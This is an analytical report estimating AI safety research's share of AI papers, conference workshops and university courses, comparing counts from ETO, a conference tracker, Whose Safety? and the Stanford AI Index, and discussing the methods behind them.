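A few famous papers can raise averages like these, but ETO's figures for the United States show that safety articles still average more citations than AI articles when the most-cited articles are excluded from both groups. The 1,643 American safety articles among the most-cited 10% worldwide for their year average 235.3 citations and account for about 68% of all citations to American safety articles. The other 10,186 average about 18 citations, compared with about 10.5 for American AI articles outside AI's own most-cited group.

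ETO's averages don't show that AI researchers in general value safety work more highly. Citation habits differ between specialties, and a paper on adversarial examples belongs to a large, active literature, while a paper that uses machine learning to forecast electricity demand may have few potential readers. The averages also don't show how many of the citations come from other safety researchers.

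### What "all AI papers" includes

ETO counts an article as AI if a model trained on the subject tags of online preprints classifies it as AI from its title or abstract, whatever its discipline. The count therefore includes much work that uses AI as a tool. Nearly 200,000 of the articles from 2019 to 2024 apply AI to medicine, roughly a tenth of the total, and their number grew 213% over the period. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles, more than Meta or Nvidia.

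Removing the medical articles would raise the pooled share from about 3.0% to 3.4% if every safety article stayed in. The actual rise would be smaller, because some safety articles are about medical systems and would be removed too. Removing applied work in every other field would raise the share further, but ETO's published totals don't show by how much.

Stanford's AI Index has a narrower scope, counting only AI publications within computer science. It counts about 258,000 in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. ETO's total averages about 307,000 a year for 2019–2024, and its figure for 2024 alone should be higher. Dividing ETO's safety count by the AI Index total would overstate safety's share, because ETO also includes safety papers from outside computer science.

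The choice of denominator affects both the size of safety's share and whether it appears to rise or fall. AI publications in computer science grew 6.3% in 2024. In the natural sciences, AI publications grew 26% in 2025, to about 80,150, according to Stanford HAI's *Science* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index. If safety research grew by 15% a year, it would rise relative to the first group and fall relative to the second.

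Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on them for 2019–2024, with output growing 886% over that period. Among the ten leading countries for safety research, only India increased its safety output that fast. Safety research has therefore almost certainly shrunk relative to language-model research while growing relative to AI as a whole. Language-model research started from almost nothing, which makes its growth rate look large, but the comparison matters to people who think the main hazards come from these models.

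The right denominator depends on the question. If the question is how much attention society gives to the hazards of AI, wherever it is used, there is reason to keep the hospital and power-grid papers, since those systems can also fail. AI researchers' own work is a better denominator for judging whether they have accepted safety as part of their subject. At the largest machine-learning conferences, which publish much less applied work, safety's recent share is higher than ETO's figure, even when safety is defined more narrowly.

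Some articles are missing from both the safety count and the AI count. ETO's models run only on articles with an English title or abstract, and ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals. If the missing Chinese articles resemble the ones ETO has, of which 1.5% are about safety, the true world share is lower than 3%. If half a million articles were missing, for example, the share would be about 2.7%.

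Recent papers also take time to reach the databases. ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. This delay lowers the counts of both safety papers and all AI papers, and the share stays accurate only if safety papers and other AI papers reach the databases equally fast. Safety papers posted directly as preprints may arrive sooner than medical AI papers that wait for a journal. The share for the latest year would then start too high and fall as the missing papers arrived.

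Unpublished company research is a larger gap, and it won't close with time. Semafor reported in 2024 that Google and Microsoft were among the largest contributors of safety papers, but that much of this work dated from before ChatGPT and big technology companies had since begun to publish less. OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's study. Semafor also reported that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main backer is a prominent supporter of AI safety. A low share strengthens the case for more safety funding, so ETO's critics have a reason to check its work. But ETO's broad definition raises the share, and anyone can redo the count using the public labels in OpenAlex.

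## Measuring safety's share at the largest machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences rather than in journals: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The papers at these conferences show what AI researchers work on, without most of the applied research included in ETO's count.

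*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* introduces the conference tracker whose sorting rules appear above. The tracker used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Under its narrow definition, 2,328 of them (4.2%) were safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
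| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In 2023, still only about one in 65 accepted papers was about safety. The next year, the number of safety papers rose 3.7-fold, while the total rose 35%. Most papers accepted in 2024 probably date from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the jump.

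The researchers report that the share has risen roughly 25-fold since 2019, but that figure depends on just nine safety papers from that year. If the model had found 12, the rise would be 19-fold. The 101 papers from 2023 are a more reliable baseline, and the share has risen about 5.5-fold since then.

Classification errors could not have produced this growth unless they became much more common. Even if all nine safety labels from 2019 were mistakes, the model mislabelled only 0.3% of that year's papers. For mistakes to account for half of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026, it would have had to mislabel more than 4% of the non-safety papers, at least 13 times the 2019 rate. Some increase is plausible, since far more papers now deal with training chatbots, which are the hardest to classify, but a 13-fold increase seems unlikely.

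The tracker covers only accepted papers, so it can't show directly whether authors submitted more safety work or reviewers became more favorable to it. But reviewers can explain only part of the rise. The conferences accept roughly 20% to 30% of submissions, so if safety papers were accepted at about the usual rate in 2019, accepting every one of them in 2026 would have raised their share at most fivefold. Safety's share of submissions must therefore also have grown at least fivefold.

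### Comparing 2026 with earlier years

As of early September 2026, the tracker had no papers from that year's NeurIPS, which takes place in December. If NeurIPS usually had a much lower safety share than the other two conferences, leaving it out would exaggerate the growth in 2026.

Differences between the conferences would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole rise in safety's share from 6.1% to 8.3%. *Whose Safety?* lists 5,286 accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2025, 3,703 at ICLR and 3,330 at ICML. For safety's share at ICLR and ICML to have been 8.3% in 2025, those two conferences would have needed about 587 of that year's 744 safety papers. That would leave 157 for NeurIPS, or 3.0% of its papers. The tracker's makers report that the three conferences have similar shares, so at least some of the rise is almost certainly real.

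If the shares were equal in 2025, ICLR and ICML accepted about 427 safety papers that year. They accepted 999 in 2026, which would be 2.3 times as many, while they accepted 1.7 times as many papers overall.

This growth did not require displacing other work, because both conferences expanded. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 papers, up from 3,704 the year before by its own count, which leaves about 6,600 for ICML, twice its 2025 total. Assuming equal shares, safety papers took about 12% of the nearly 5,000 additional places, and other research took the rest.

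The 2026 figure also covers slightly older research than its date suggests, because researchers submitted their ICLR 2026 papers in September 2025. NeurIPS comes last in the year, so adding it would probably raise the 2026 share if the trend continued.

### What the safety papers are about

*Whose Safety?* sorts 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into subjects similar to the tracker's, so the two breakdowns are easy to compare.

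| Subject | Meaning | Tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against harmful use | 199 | 124 |
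| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching a system in use for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
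| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Preventing harm even if a model is misaligned | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI's development and planning for it | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave, for study | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI to cause biological harm | 3 | 1 |
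| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 1 |
| Other evaluations and auditing | Testing for other harms, and outside inspection | – | 104 |

In the tracker, interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness make up 61% of safety papers. These subjects have obvious uses for people who don't worry about catastrophe. A company may want to know why its model fails, make its chatbot follow instructions or stop customers from tricking it. Excluding every paper on interpretability and alignment training would cut safety's pooled share in the tracker from 4.2% to 2.2%.

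Six subjects bear more directly on whether people could keep a powerful AI system in check: scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming, control and model organisms. Together they account for 320 papers, or 14% of safety papers and 0.6% of all accepted papers. Without scalable oversight, the total is 156, or 0.3% of all accepted papers. *Whose Safety?* finds 161 papers on the same six subjects, or 0.2% of the 69,290 it covers.

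The count of 320 may leave out papers that could help people control advanced AI. Each paper counts under one main subject, so an interpretability paper about detecting lies may count only as interpretability. Researchers may also publish work on control or scheming mainly outside these conferences. Even so, safety's 8.3% share does not include hundreds of papers on scheming AI systems.

Counts for individual subjects are less reliable than the total. The tracker has more papers on adversarial robustness than *Whose Safety?* does and fewer on red-teaming, but together the two subjects make up 25% of safety papers in both counts. The two models seem to label the same kind of research differently.

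The two studies also differ on how the mix of subjects has changed. The tracker's makers say adversarial robustness was the largest subject in 2020–2022 and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* describes a shift from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. One likely reason is that *Whose Safety?* puts robustness research on single-task systems under reliability, which would remove many early papers. The tracker also has only 105 safety papers for 2020–2022. Three-quarters of its safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, so its breakdown for all years mostly describes recent research.

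### Comparing the tracker with other counts

*Whose Safety?* covers NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and seven other conferences, including the main ones for language technology and AI ethics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI and two ethics conferences. It sorts the papers into four overlapping groups: privacy, fairness, transparency, and "security and safety".

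The last column below divides the AI Index's security and safety counts by the totals of accepted papers reported in *Whose Safety?*, so its percentages are approximate.

| Year | Tracker, three conferences | *Whose Safety?*, ten conferences | Stanford HAI, security and safety, six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 0.7% | – | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 1.0% | – | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
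| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The tracker and *Whose Safety?* agree closely on the level and timing of the rise. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams have different sympathies. BlueDot, which runs safety courses, supported the tracker with a grant, while *Whose Safety?* criticises the safety field for ignoring harm to Black people. However, their results are only partly independent, because both teams used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts and chose narrow definitions, and 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

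By contrast, Stanford HAI's AI Index describes responsible AI's share of papers as flat since 2019. In 2025 that share was 8.0% at NeurIPS, 7.7% at ICML and 7.6% at ICLR. The number of security and safety papers at all six conferences grew from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, but most of that increase matched the growth of the conferences themselves.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The AI Index counts protection against cyber threats and the safety of industrial systems, both studied long before chatbots, so its security and safety share would start higher and grow more slowly than the tracker's. If the newer research replaced older work on responsible AI, the overall share could have stayed flat while the tracker's rose.

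Replacement doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In *Whose Safety?*, ethics papers stayed at 5% to 7% of the total while safety's share grew, so their combined share rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. The AI Index may also be missing newer papers that don't contain its keywords. It counts 641 security and safety papers at six conferences in 2025, while the tracker counts 744 at only three of them under a narrow definition. Some of the missing papers may be in the AI Index's transparency group, which could include interpretability.

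Some of the AI Index's yearly changes are suspiciously large as well. Responsible AI fell from about 13% of AAAI papers in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Over the same year, the number of responsible AI papers from the United States halved from 788 to 394, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. The AI Index calls this reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing. A change in how it collects papers or assigns them to countries could also produce such swings.

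### Subject areas that authors choose

Authors who submit a paper to ICLR choose a primary area for it, so no classifier is needed. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that 535 ICLR 2024 papers were in the area "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". These must include rejected submissions, because the areas with reported counts total more than 5,200 papers and ICLR accepted only 2,260 that year. The societal area was therefore at most about 10% of submissions.

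That limit is consistent with the tracker's 4.2% for all three conferences in 2024, but it is a weak test of that figure. The area includes fairness and privacy, which the tracker puts in other categories, and authors may choose another area for a paper on interpretability.

ICLR has since added "alignment" to the area's name and has a separate area for "interpretability and explainable AI". The new name is a small sign of acceptance, because the organisers now treat alignment as a main subject authors might choose. The change also makes earlier and later counts hard to compare.

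The alignment and safety area still contains very different kinds of work. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, submitted under this area, won one of the conference's outstanding-paper awards (ICLR, 2025). It shows that safety training can change little beyond the first few words of a model's answers, which leaves the model open to simple attacks. Researchers also chose this area for an ICLR 2026 submission about training a shared model without pooling people's private data.

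A looser method can produce a much larger share. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted ICLR posters into overlapping topics and put 953 of them, or 17.6%, under safety, alignment and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules). That is about twice the tracker's share for ICLR and ICML. The listed topics add up to 227%, so the average poster belongs to more than two topics. A paper on image generation that also tests for harmful pictures could count under both image generation and safety.

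PIRA Blog also classified 42% of the posters under large language models and other foundation models, meaning large models that people adapt to many tasks. The tracker's definition of safety centres on frontier systems, and there was little of that kind to study in 2019. Safety's share may therefore have grown largely because language models became a much bigger part of the conferences. A yearly count of language-model papers would show whether safety's share of those papers is growing too.

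### Errors and missing papers

No independent group appears to have validated the tracker's labels, but the checks in *Whose Safety?* offer some indirect evidence of how reliable this kind of classification is. The paper had a second language model, Google's Gemma 4, classify samples using the same instructions.

The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the subject was central to a paper or a side issue, with a kappa of 0.46. One author then judged the disputed labels and agreed with the original model in 96 of 131 cases.

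Decisions about side issues can change the count considerably. DeepSeek first selected 3,172 possible safety papers, and a closer reading removed almost a third of them. Keeping them all would have raised the total by 45%. The agreement figures combine safety and ethics, so they don't show how well the models distinguish the two.

The tracker leaves out preprints (papers posted online without peer review), workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then picked out those it judged to be about safety, which produced a database of close to 4,000 papers, most with preprints online. Even if this database contained every safety paper the tracker has for 2020–2026, about 1,700 of its papers would be missing from the tracker.

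Calculating a share from those 1,700 papers would require counting the missing papers in the rest of AI too. The database over-represents work that cites its starting papers, and it covers blog posts poorly. Its compiler thinks most of the papers are not substantive, and that many authors write them to build academic careers rather than to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If so, the growth would be weaker evidence of progress on safety, but it would still show that an academic can build a career on the subject.

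### Reconciling 2% with 8.3%

The estimates that safety makes up 2% and 8.3% of AI research measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that safety's share quadrupled in a few years. The 2% figure, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers six years of AI articles from every discipline under a broad definition. The tracker's 8.3% covers only 2026, at two machine-learning conferences and under a narrow definition.

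| Count | Years | Papers covered | Definition | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's first edition | 2017–2022 | All AI articles | Broad | 2% stated, 2.5% from the counts |
| ETO's latest data | 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Broad | About 3% |
| Tracker | 2019–2024 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Narrow | 1.9% |
| Tracker | 2025 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Narrow | 6.1% |
| Tracker | 2026 | ICLR and ICML | Narrow | 8.3% |

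The tracker's figure is higher than ETO's only because it includes 2025 and 2026 and reports each year separately. Over 2019–2024, the latest period in ETO's data, the tracker's pooled share is 1.9%, lower than ETO's 3%.

When the years match, the choice of papers and the definition of safety have opposite effects on safety's measured share. Safety in a broad sense is more common at machine-learning conferences than in AI research generally, by a factor of about 2.6 if the AI Index's flat 8% is roughly right. But for 2019–2024, the narrow definition captures only about a quarter as many conference papers as the AI Index's broad one, which more than offsets that difference.

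Applying the same ratio to ETO's 3% suggests that narrow safety research made up about 0.7% of all AI articles in those years. This is a rough guess because the AI Index includes privacy, which ETO mostly excludes, and its keywords seem to miss some papers. The narrow share may also be smaller outside the leading conferences, where fewer authors study frontier systems.

ETO's figure is the share of the world's research on AI and its uses that aims to make AI systems safe and reliable, and 3% is now a better figure for that share than 2%. The tracker's 8.3% is the share of current papers at leading machine-learning conferences that deal mainly with the risks of advanced AI. It is the more useful figure for a doctoral student who wants to know whether she could publish safety work at those conferences. A hospital regulator can't learn from either figure how much medical AI research deals with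 safety.

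## Counting workshops, specialist conferences and university courses

A workshop at a large conference usually lasts a day and has invited speakers, posters and short papers, many of them on unfinished work. Researchers who want to run one apply to the conference for a room. Applications always outnumber rooms, so each safety workshop takes a place that people in other subjects wanted. The share of workshops that are about safety is therefore more informative than their number, which can rise just because a conference moves to a larger venue.

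### How organisers win a slot

Workshop organisers for NeurIPS 2024 submitted a proposal of up to three pages, plus two pages about themselves, according to Salim, Han and colleagues in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*. In 2026, NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each proposal. The reviewers judged its originality, likely impact, speakers and practical arrangements. The workshop chairs, a handful of researchers, then made the selection and tried to balance research areas. Under NeurIPS guidance from 2025, the chairs decide by consensus and judgment rather than simply adding up the scores.

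ICML's process in 2026 relied even more on the organisers' personal judgement. Neu and Paquette explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose the programme themselves, without outside reviewers. They divided 247 proposals between them and removed those with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, which left about 70. They then grouped these by topic, reread them and chose 44 over several video calls. They acknowledge that some of the last decisions reflected their own scientific taste.

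A workshop slot is therefore a sign of acceptance by a few people with a view of the whole field. The chairs' announcements show that slots have also become harder to win. The announcements for earlier years are by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues for NeurIPS 2022; *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues); *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2022); and *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues). ICLR (2026) gives the latest figures for that conference.

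| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

The 2026 figures leave out invalid proposals. The number of workshop slots depends mostly on the venue. ICLR doubled its programme in 2025, and NeurIPS has 102 workshops in 2026 because it is meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta at once.

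NeurIPS does not pay travel costs for workshop organisers or speakers, though some workshops have found outside funding. A safety foundation could strengthen a proposal by paying for famous speakers to travel, but the workshop chairs would still have to choose it.

### Safety's fraction of the slots

ICLR first held workshops on particular topics in 2019, and one of them was Safe ML. Krakovna (2019), one of its organisers, writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that they wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. NeurIPS held a workshop called *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* the same year. The conference tracker found hardly any safety papers from 2019, so these conferences had safety workshops before they had many safety papers. The existence of a safety workshop is therefore not evidence of a recent change.

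Measuring a trend in workshops requires counting titles under a fixed rule. The simplest rule, which is to include every title with the word "safe", "safety" or "alignment", works badly. It finds no safety workshops at NeurIPS 2023, although one was about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. At ICLR it includes *Representational Alignment*, which is about whether brains and artificial networks represent things in similar ways. In the ICLR 2026 programme, that workshop's organisers count 688 submissions on the subject to that year's conference, up from 303 two years earlier. A count based on the word "alignment" would attribute some of that growth to safety.

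A better rule follows the tracker's narrow definition. A title counts if it names one of these subjects:

- AI safety in general, or alignment with people
- interpretability of models
- attacks on models, and the security of models and agents
- safeguards against misuse
- governance or regulation of AI

Titles that offer only explainability, fairness, privacy or general trustworthiness don't count. The next table applies both rules to the published programmes.

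| Programme | Workshops | Titles with the keywords | Titles that fit the subject rule | Share under the subject rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 63 | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 0 | 3 | 5.2% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 3 | 7 | 12.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | 55 | 0 | 5 | 9.1% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 3 | 5 | 4.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 2.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 5.0% |
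| ICML 2026 | 44 | 3 | 5 | 11.4% |

The 2025 row covers only the NeurIPS workshops in San Diego. NeurIPS also held workshops in Mexico City that year, so the total and the share do not cover the whole conference. ICML's announcement lists 43 of its 44 workshops, and the missing one could be a sixth with a safety title. The 2022 total includes a workshop on adversarial machine learning and the law that was later cancelled.

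These are the titles behind the subject count, some of them shortened:

| Programme | Titles counted |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | Machine Learning Safety |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Backdoors in Deep Learning; Multi-Agent Security; Regulatable ML |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Red Teaming GenAI; Pluralistic Alignment; Interpretable AI; Regulatable ML; Safe Generative AI; New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning; Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents |
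| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | Lock-LLM; Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI; Regulatable ML; Mechanistic Interpretability; CogInterp |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; Agents in the Wild; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Foundations of Language Model Security |
| ICLR 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment |
| ICLR 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Principled Design for Trustworthy AI |
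| ICML 2026 | Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents; Technical AI Governance Research; Agents in the Wild; Mechanistic Interpretability; Pluralistic Alignment |

Another reader would include different workshops. This count excludes *Workshop on Child Safety in AI*, at NeurIPS 2026, because its title suggests harms to children rather than risks from advanced AI. It also excludes ICLR's 2025 workshop on watermarking AI-generated content, though watermarking might qualify as a safeguard.

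At ICLR and ICML in 2026, seven of 84 workshops were on safety, or 8.3%, the same as the tracker's figure for safety's share of papers at the two conferences. The match is luck, because one workshop more or fewer would have made the share 9.5% or 7.1%. At NeurIPS, safety's share of workshops fell from 12.5% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2026, while its share of papers was rising. NeurIPS had 46 more workshops in 2026 than in 2024, but two fewer on safety.

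### Why slots and papers can move apart

Chance could account for much of the fall at NeurIPS. If the chairs had chosen safety workshops at the same rate in both years, about 7.6%, we would expect four in 2024 and eight in 2026. The actual counts, seven and five, are not far from those numbers, since random variation of two or three workshops would be normal.

The result also depends on which titles are counted. Ten other workshop titles at NeurIPS 2026 refer to something trustworthy, reliable or responsible, compared with three in 2024. If all of them counted, the share would fall much less, from 17.9% in 2024 to 14.7% in 2026. But some of these workshops are about clinical trials or quantum machine learning, so the broader count is a poor measure of work on risks from advanced AI.

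Chairs also limit the number of workshops on popular subjects. Walcott-Bryant and colleagues tried to avoid workshops with very similar topics at ICLR 2023, and the chairs for 2026 didn't want the same topics, speakers and organisers to recur. At ICML 2026, at least 60 of the 247 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, but only eight of the 43 listed workshops mention agents. At most 13% of those proposals succeeded, compared with about 19% of the others. If proposals on a subject double, it may therefore get few or no extra workshops. Workshop counts are probably a better measure of how many distinct themes a field has than of its size.

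The chairs' announcements don't give the number of rejected safety proposals, which would help explain a fall in accepted ones. If safety proposals at NeurIPS had doubled while acceptances fell, interest would be growing and the limited number of workshop slots would be holding down the count. If proposals had fallen too, researchers would be either losing interest in organising safety workshops or covering safety in workshops with other names.

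Safety also seems to be covered in workshops that aren't named for it. Nine of the 40 workshop descriptions at ICLR 2026 use the word "safe" or "safety", including one on financial systems and one on the memory of AI agents, but only two titles do. At NeurIPS 2025, the workshop on long conversations with language models listed the loss of alignment over time among its main problems. According to its description, one ICML 2026 workshop, probably *Trustworthy AI for Good*, is meant to bring the AI safety community together with people who study AI's effects on society. A count of dedicated safety workshops misses this work, much as keyword searches miss safety papers written in ordinary machine-learning language.

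Workshop descriptions are poor evidence by themselves because organisers write them partly to attract chairs and participants. For example, the organisers of *Agents in the Wild* at ICLR 2026 call it the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in real use, but NeurIPS had hosted *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* less than two years earlier.

Workshop counts can also overstate how many separate groups of researchers have taken up safety, because one series can fill several slots. *Agents in the Wild* appears at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2026 and accounts for three of the year's 12 safety slots. *Pluralistic Alignment*, *Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Regulatable ML* also recur in the table. A series that keeps winning slots does show lasting interest, and the ICML chairs weighed each returning series against the case for letting a new group organise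 the same topic.

Workshops also vary greatly in size. *World Models* reports over 1,500 participants at ICLR 2025, and a workshop on time series reports over 500 at NeurIPS 2024, though each takes one workshop slot. Counting workshop papers instead can count the same work twice, a problem that also affects the paper counts. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, for example, invites both unpublished papers and papers that ICML has already accepted for the main conference.

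A reliable time series would start with every workshop at the three conferences since 2019, including those at NeurIPS's extra sites. Two people would independently classify each workshop from its title and description, and report how often they agreed. They would publish the number of slots alongside the number of distinct workshop series, and look up the organisers' employers and funders, which the programmes don't list. With about 190 workshops a year, one person could do the first classification in a few days. Pooling the three conferences would also reduce the noise. In 2026, safety workshops filled 12 of the 186 slots, or 6.5%, and one workshop more or less would change that share by only about half a percentage point.

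### Events that safety organisations run themselves

Safety researchers also meet at standalone events, which don't compete for slots at a general conference. Despite its name, the Alignment Workshop is a series of such events, run by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organisation announced that the series would grow from two events a year to three and reach new regions, including Asia. Most of the money came from funders with an interest in safety, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). FAR.AI says its events have brought together thousands of researchers and policymakers, but its announcement doesn't give attendance for each event.

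That is 50% growth in events, and it required a decision by one organisation and its backers. The growth could still matter a good deal, because these workshops provide the regular contact with possible recruits that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs. But they are not evidence that the recruits' own field has accepted the subject.

The recurring events fall along a line from general to dedicated:

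| Event | Who gives it a place | What its growth would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI's alignment track | The general conference, within its main programme | The organisers expect enough good papers to justify a standing category |
| SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, another general AI conference | The conference that hosts the workshop | Continued acceptance, one slot at a time |
| The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference | An association devoted to the subject | A larger community, or one that is better at gathering |
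| Technical AI Safety Conference, Oxford | The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research | The same, with a university institute as one of the hosts |
| FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops | FAR.AI and its funders | More money and more organised recruitment |

The alignment track deserves the most weight here because it is part of the main conference, so its papers count as full publications, which can help an academic get a job. A long-running workshop such as SafeAI shows that the host conference keeps renewing it, but it adds one workshop to each year's count whether 20 people attend or 500. For such events, submissions and attendance are more useful than a list of the years they ran, provided they are reported alongside the host conference's own totals.

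The Oxford conference shows that the categories overlap. According to AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events*, an unofficial listing, the meeting on 14 May 2026 was a free, one-day event open to people without research experience, and the third since 2024. A university institute is one of the organisers, but no general machine-learning conference selected it. Its attendance is also hard to compare with that of a conference that charges hundreds of dollars, because entry was free.

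### What counts as a university course

University teaching is likely to change more slowly than workshops because a department that adds a course commits a lecturer's time, usually for several years. Students who take the course also take what they learn into jobs outside safety. However, people use "AI safety course" to mean at least four different things.

| Kind of teaching | Who has to agree | What a rising count would show |
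|---|---|---|
| A full course for credit | A lecturer and the department | The department gives safety a place in its degree |
| A module in a general AI course | Usually the lecturer alone | Lecturers think every AI student should know something about safety |
| A student reading group | A few students | Student interest |
| An outside programme, such as BlueDot Impact's | The organisation and its funders | Recruitment by dedicated safety organisations |

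Safety modules within broader courses are easy to overlook and may reach the most people. Suppose a university offers a 12-week safety course with 30 students and spends one week on safety in an introductory AI course with 600. The safety course provides 360 student-weeks of safety teaching (30 × 12), and the introductory course provides 600. If the university replaced the safety course with a second week in the introductory course, the count of safety courses would fall from one to zero, but safety teaching would rise from 960 student-weeks to 1,200.

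Safety modules in introductory AI courses would also be a better sign of mainstreaming than dedicated safety courses, for much the same reason as with general workshops. Students who choose a safety course are often already interested in the subject, whereas an introductory course includes it because the lecturer regards it as part of AI.

Unlike a university course, BlueDot Impact's programme does not need a university's approval, though its students may well attend universities. Adding its participants to course enrolments would mix growth in organisations dedicated to AI safety with growth in ordinary university departments. Reading groups raise a milder form of this problem, since an outside organisation may supply the reading list.

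No yearly count of AI safety courses has become a standard reference, as ETO's has for papers, and safety's share of all AI courses is unknown. A list of safety courses can grow even when the number being taught doesn't, because its compilers get better at finding courses over time and may leave old ones on the list after the teaching stops. Such lists also don't count all AI courses, so they can't show safety's share.

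### Building a series from course catalogues

Course catalogues contain most of the information needed for a proper count of AI safety courses, because universities publish them every year and they cover all subjects.

1. Draw a random sample of universities, say 200, from a worldwide list, with fixed numbers from each region. Nobody should pick them because they are known for safety. Follow the same universities in every year of the study.
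2. Collect their catalogues and class schedules for several spaced years, such as 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025. Old versions often survive in university archives or web archives.
3. List every credit-bearing course whose title or description is mainly about AI or machine learning. This is the denominator.
4. Count a course as a safety course if at least half of its weeks deal with safety. Record a module if a general AI course gives safety at least one full week.
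5. Apply the broad and narrow definitions separately, so that courses on AI ethics and fairness don't hide the trend in teaching about advanced AI.
6. Record enrolment, the lecturer's department and any outside funding.

Term schedules matter when counting courses because a catalogue may list courses that nobody has taught for years. Universities also tend to try out new subjects under a generic title such as "Special Topics in Computer Science" and give the actual subject only in that term's schedule. A search of catalogue titles would miss safety courses taught this way in their first years, then show a jump when departments gave them permanent names.

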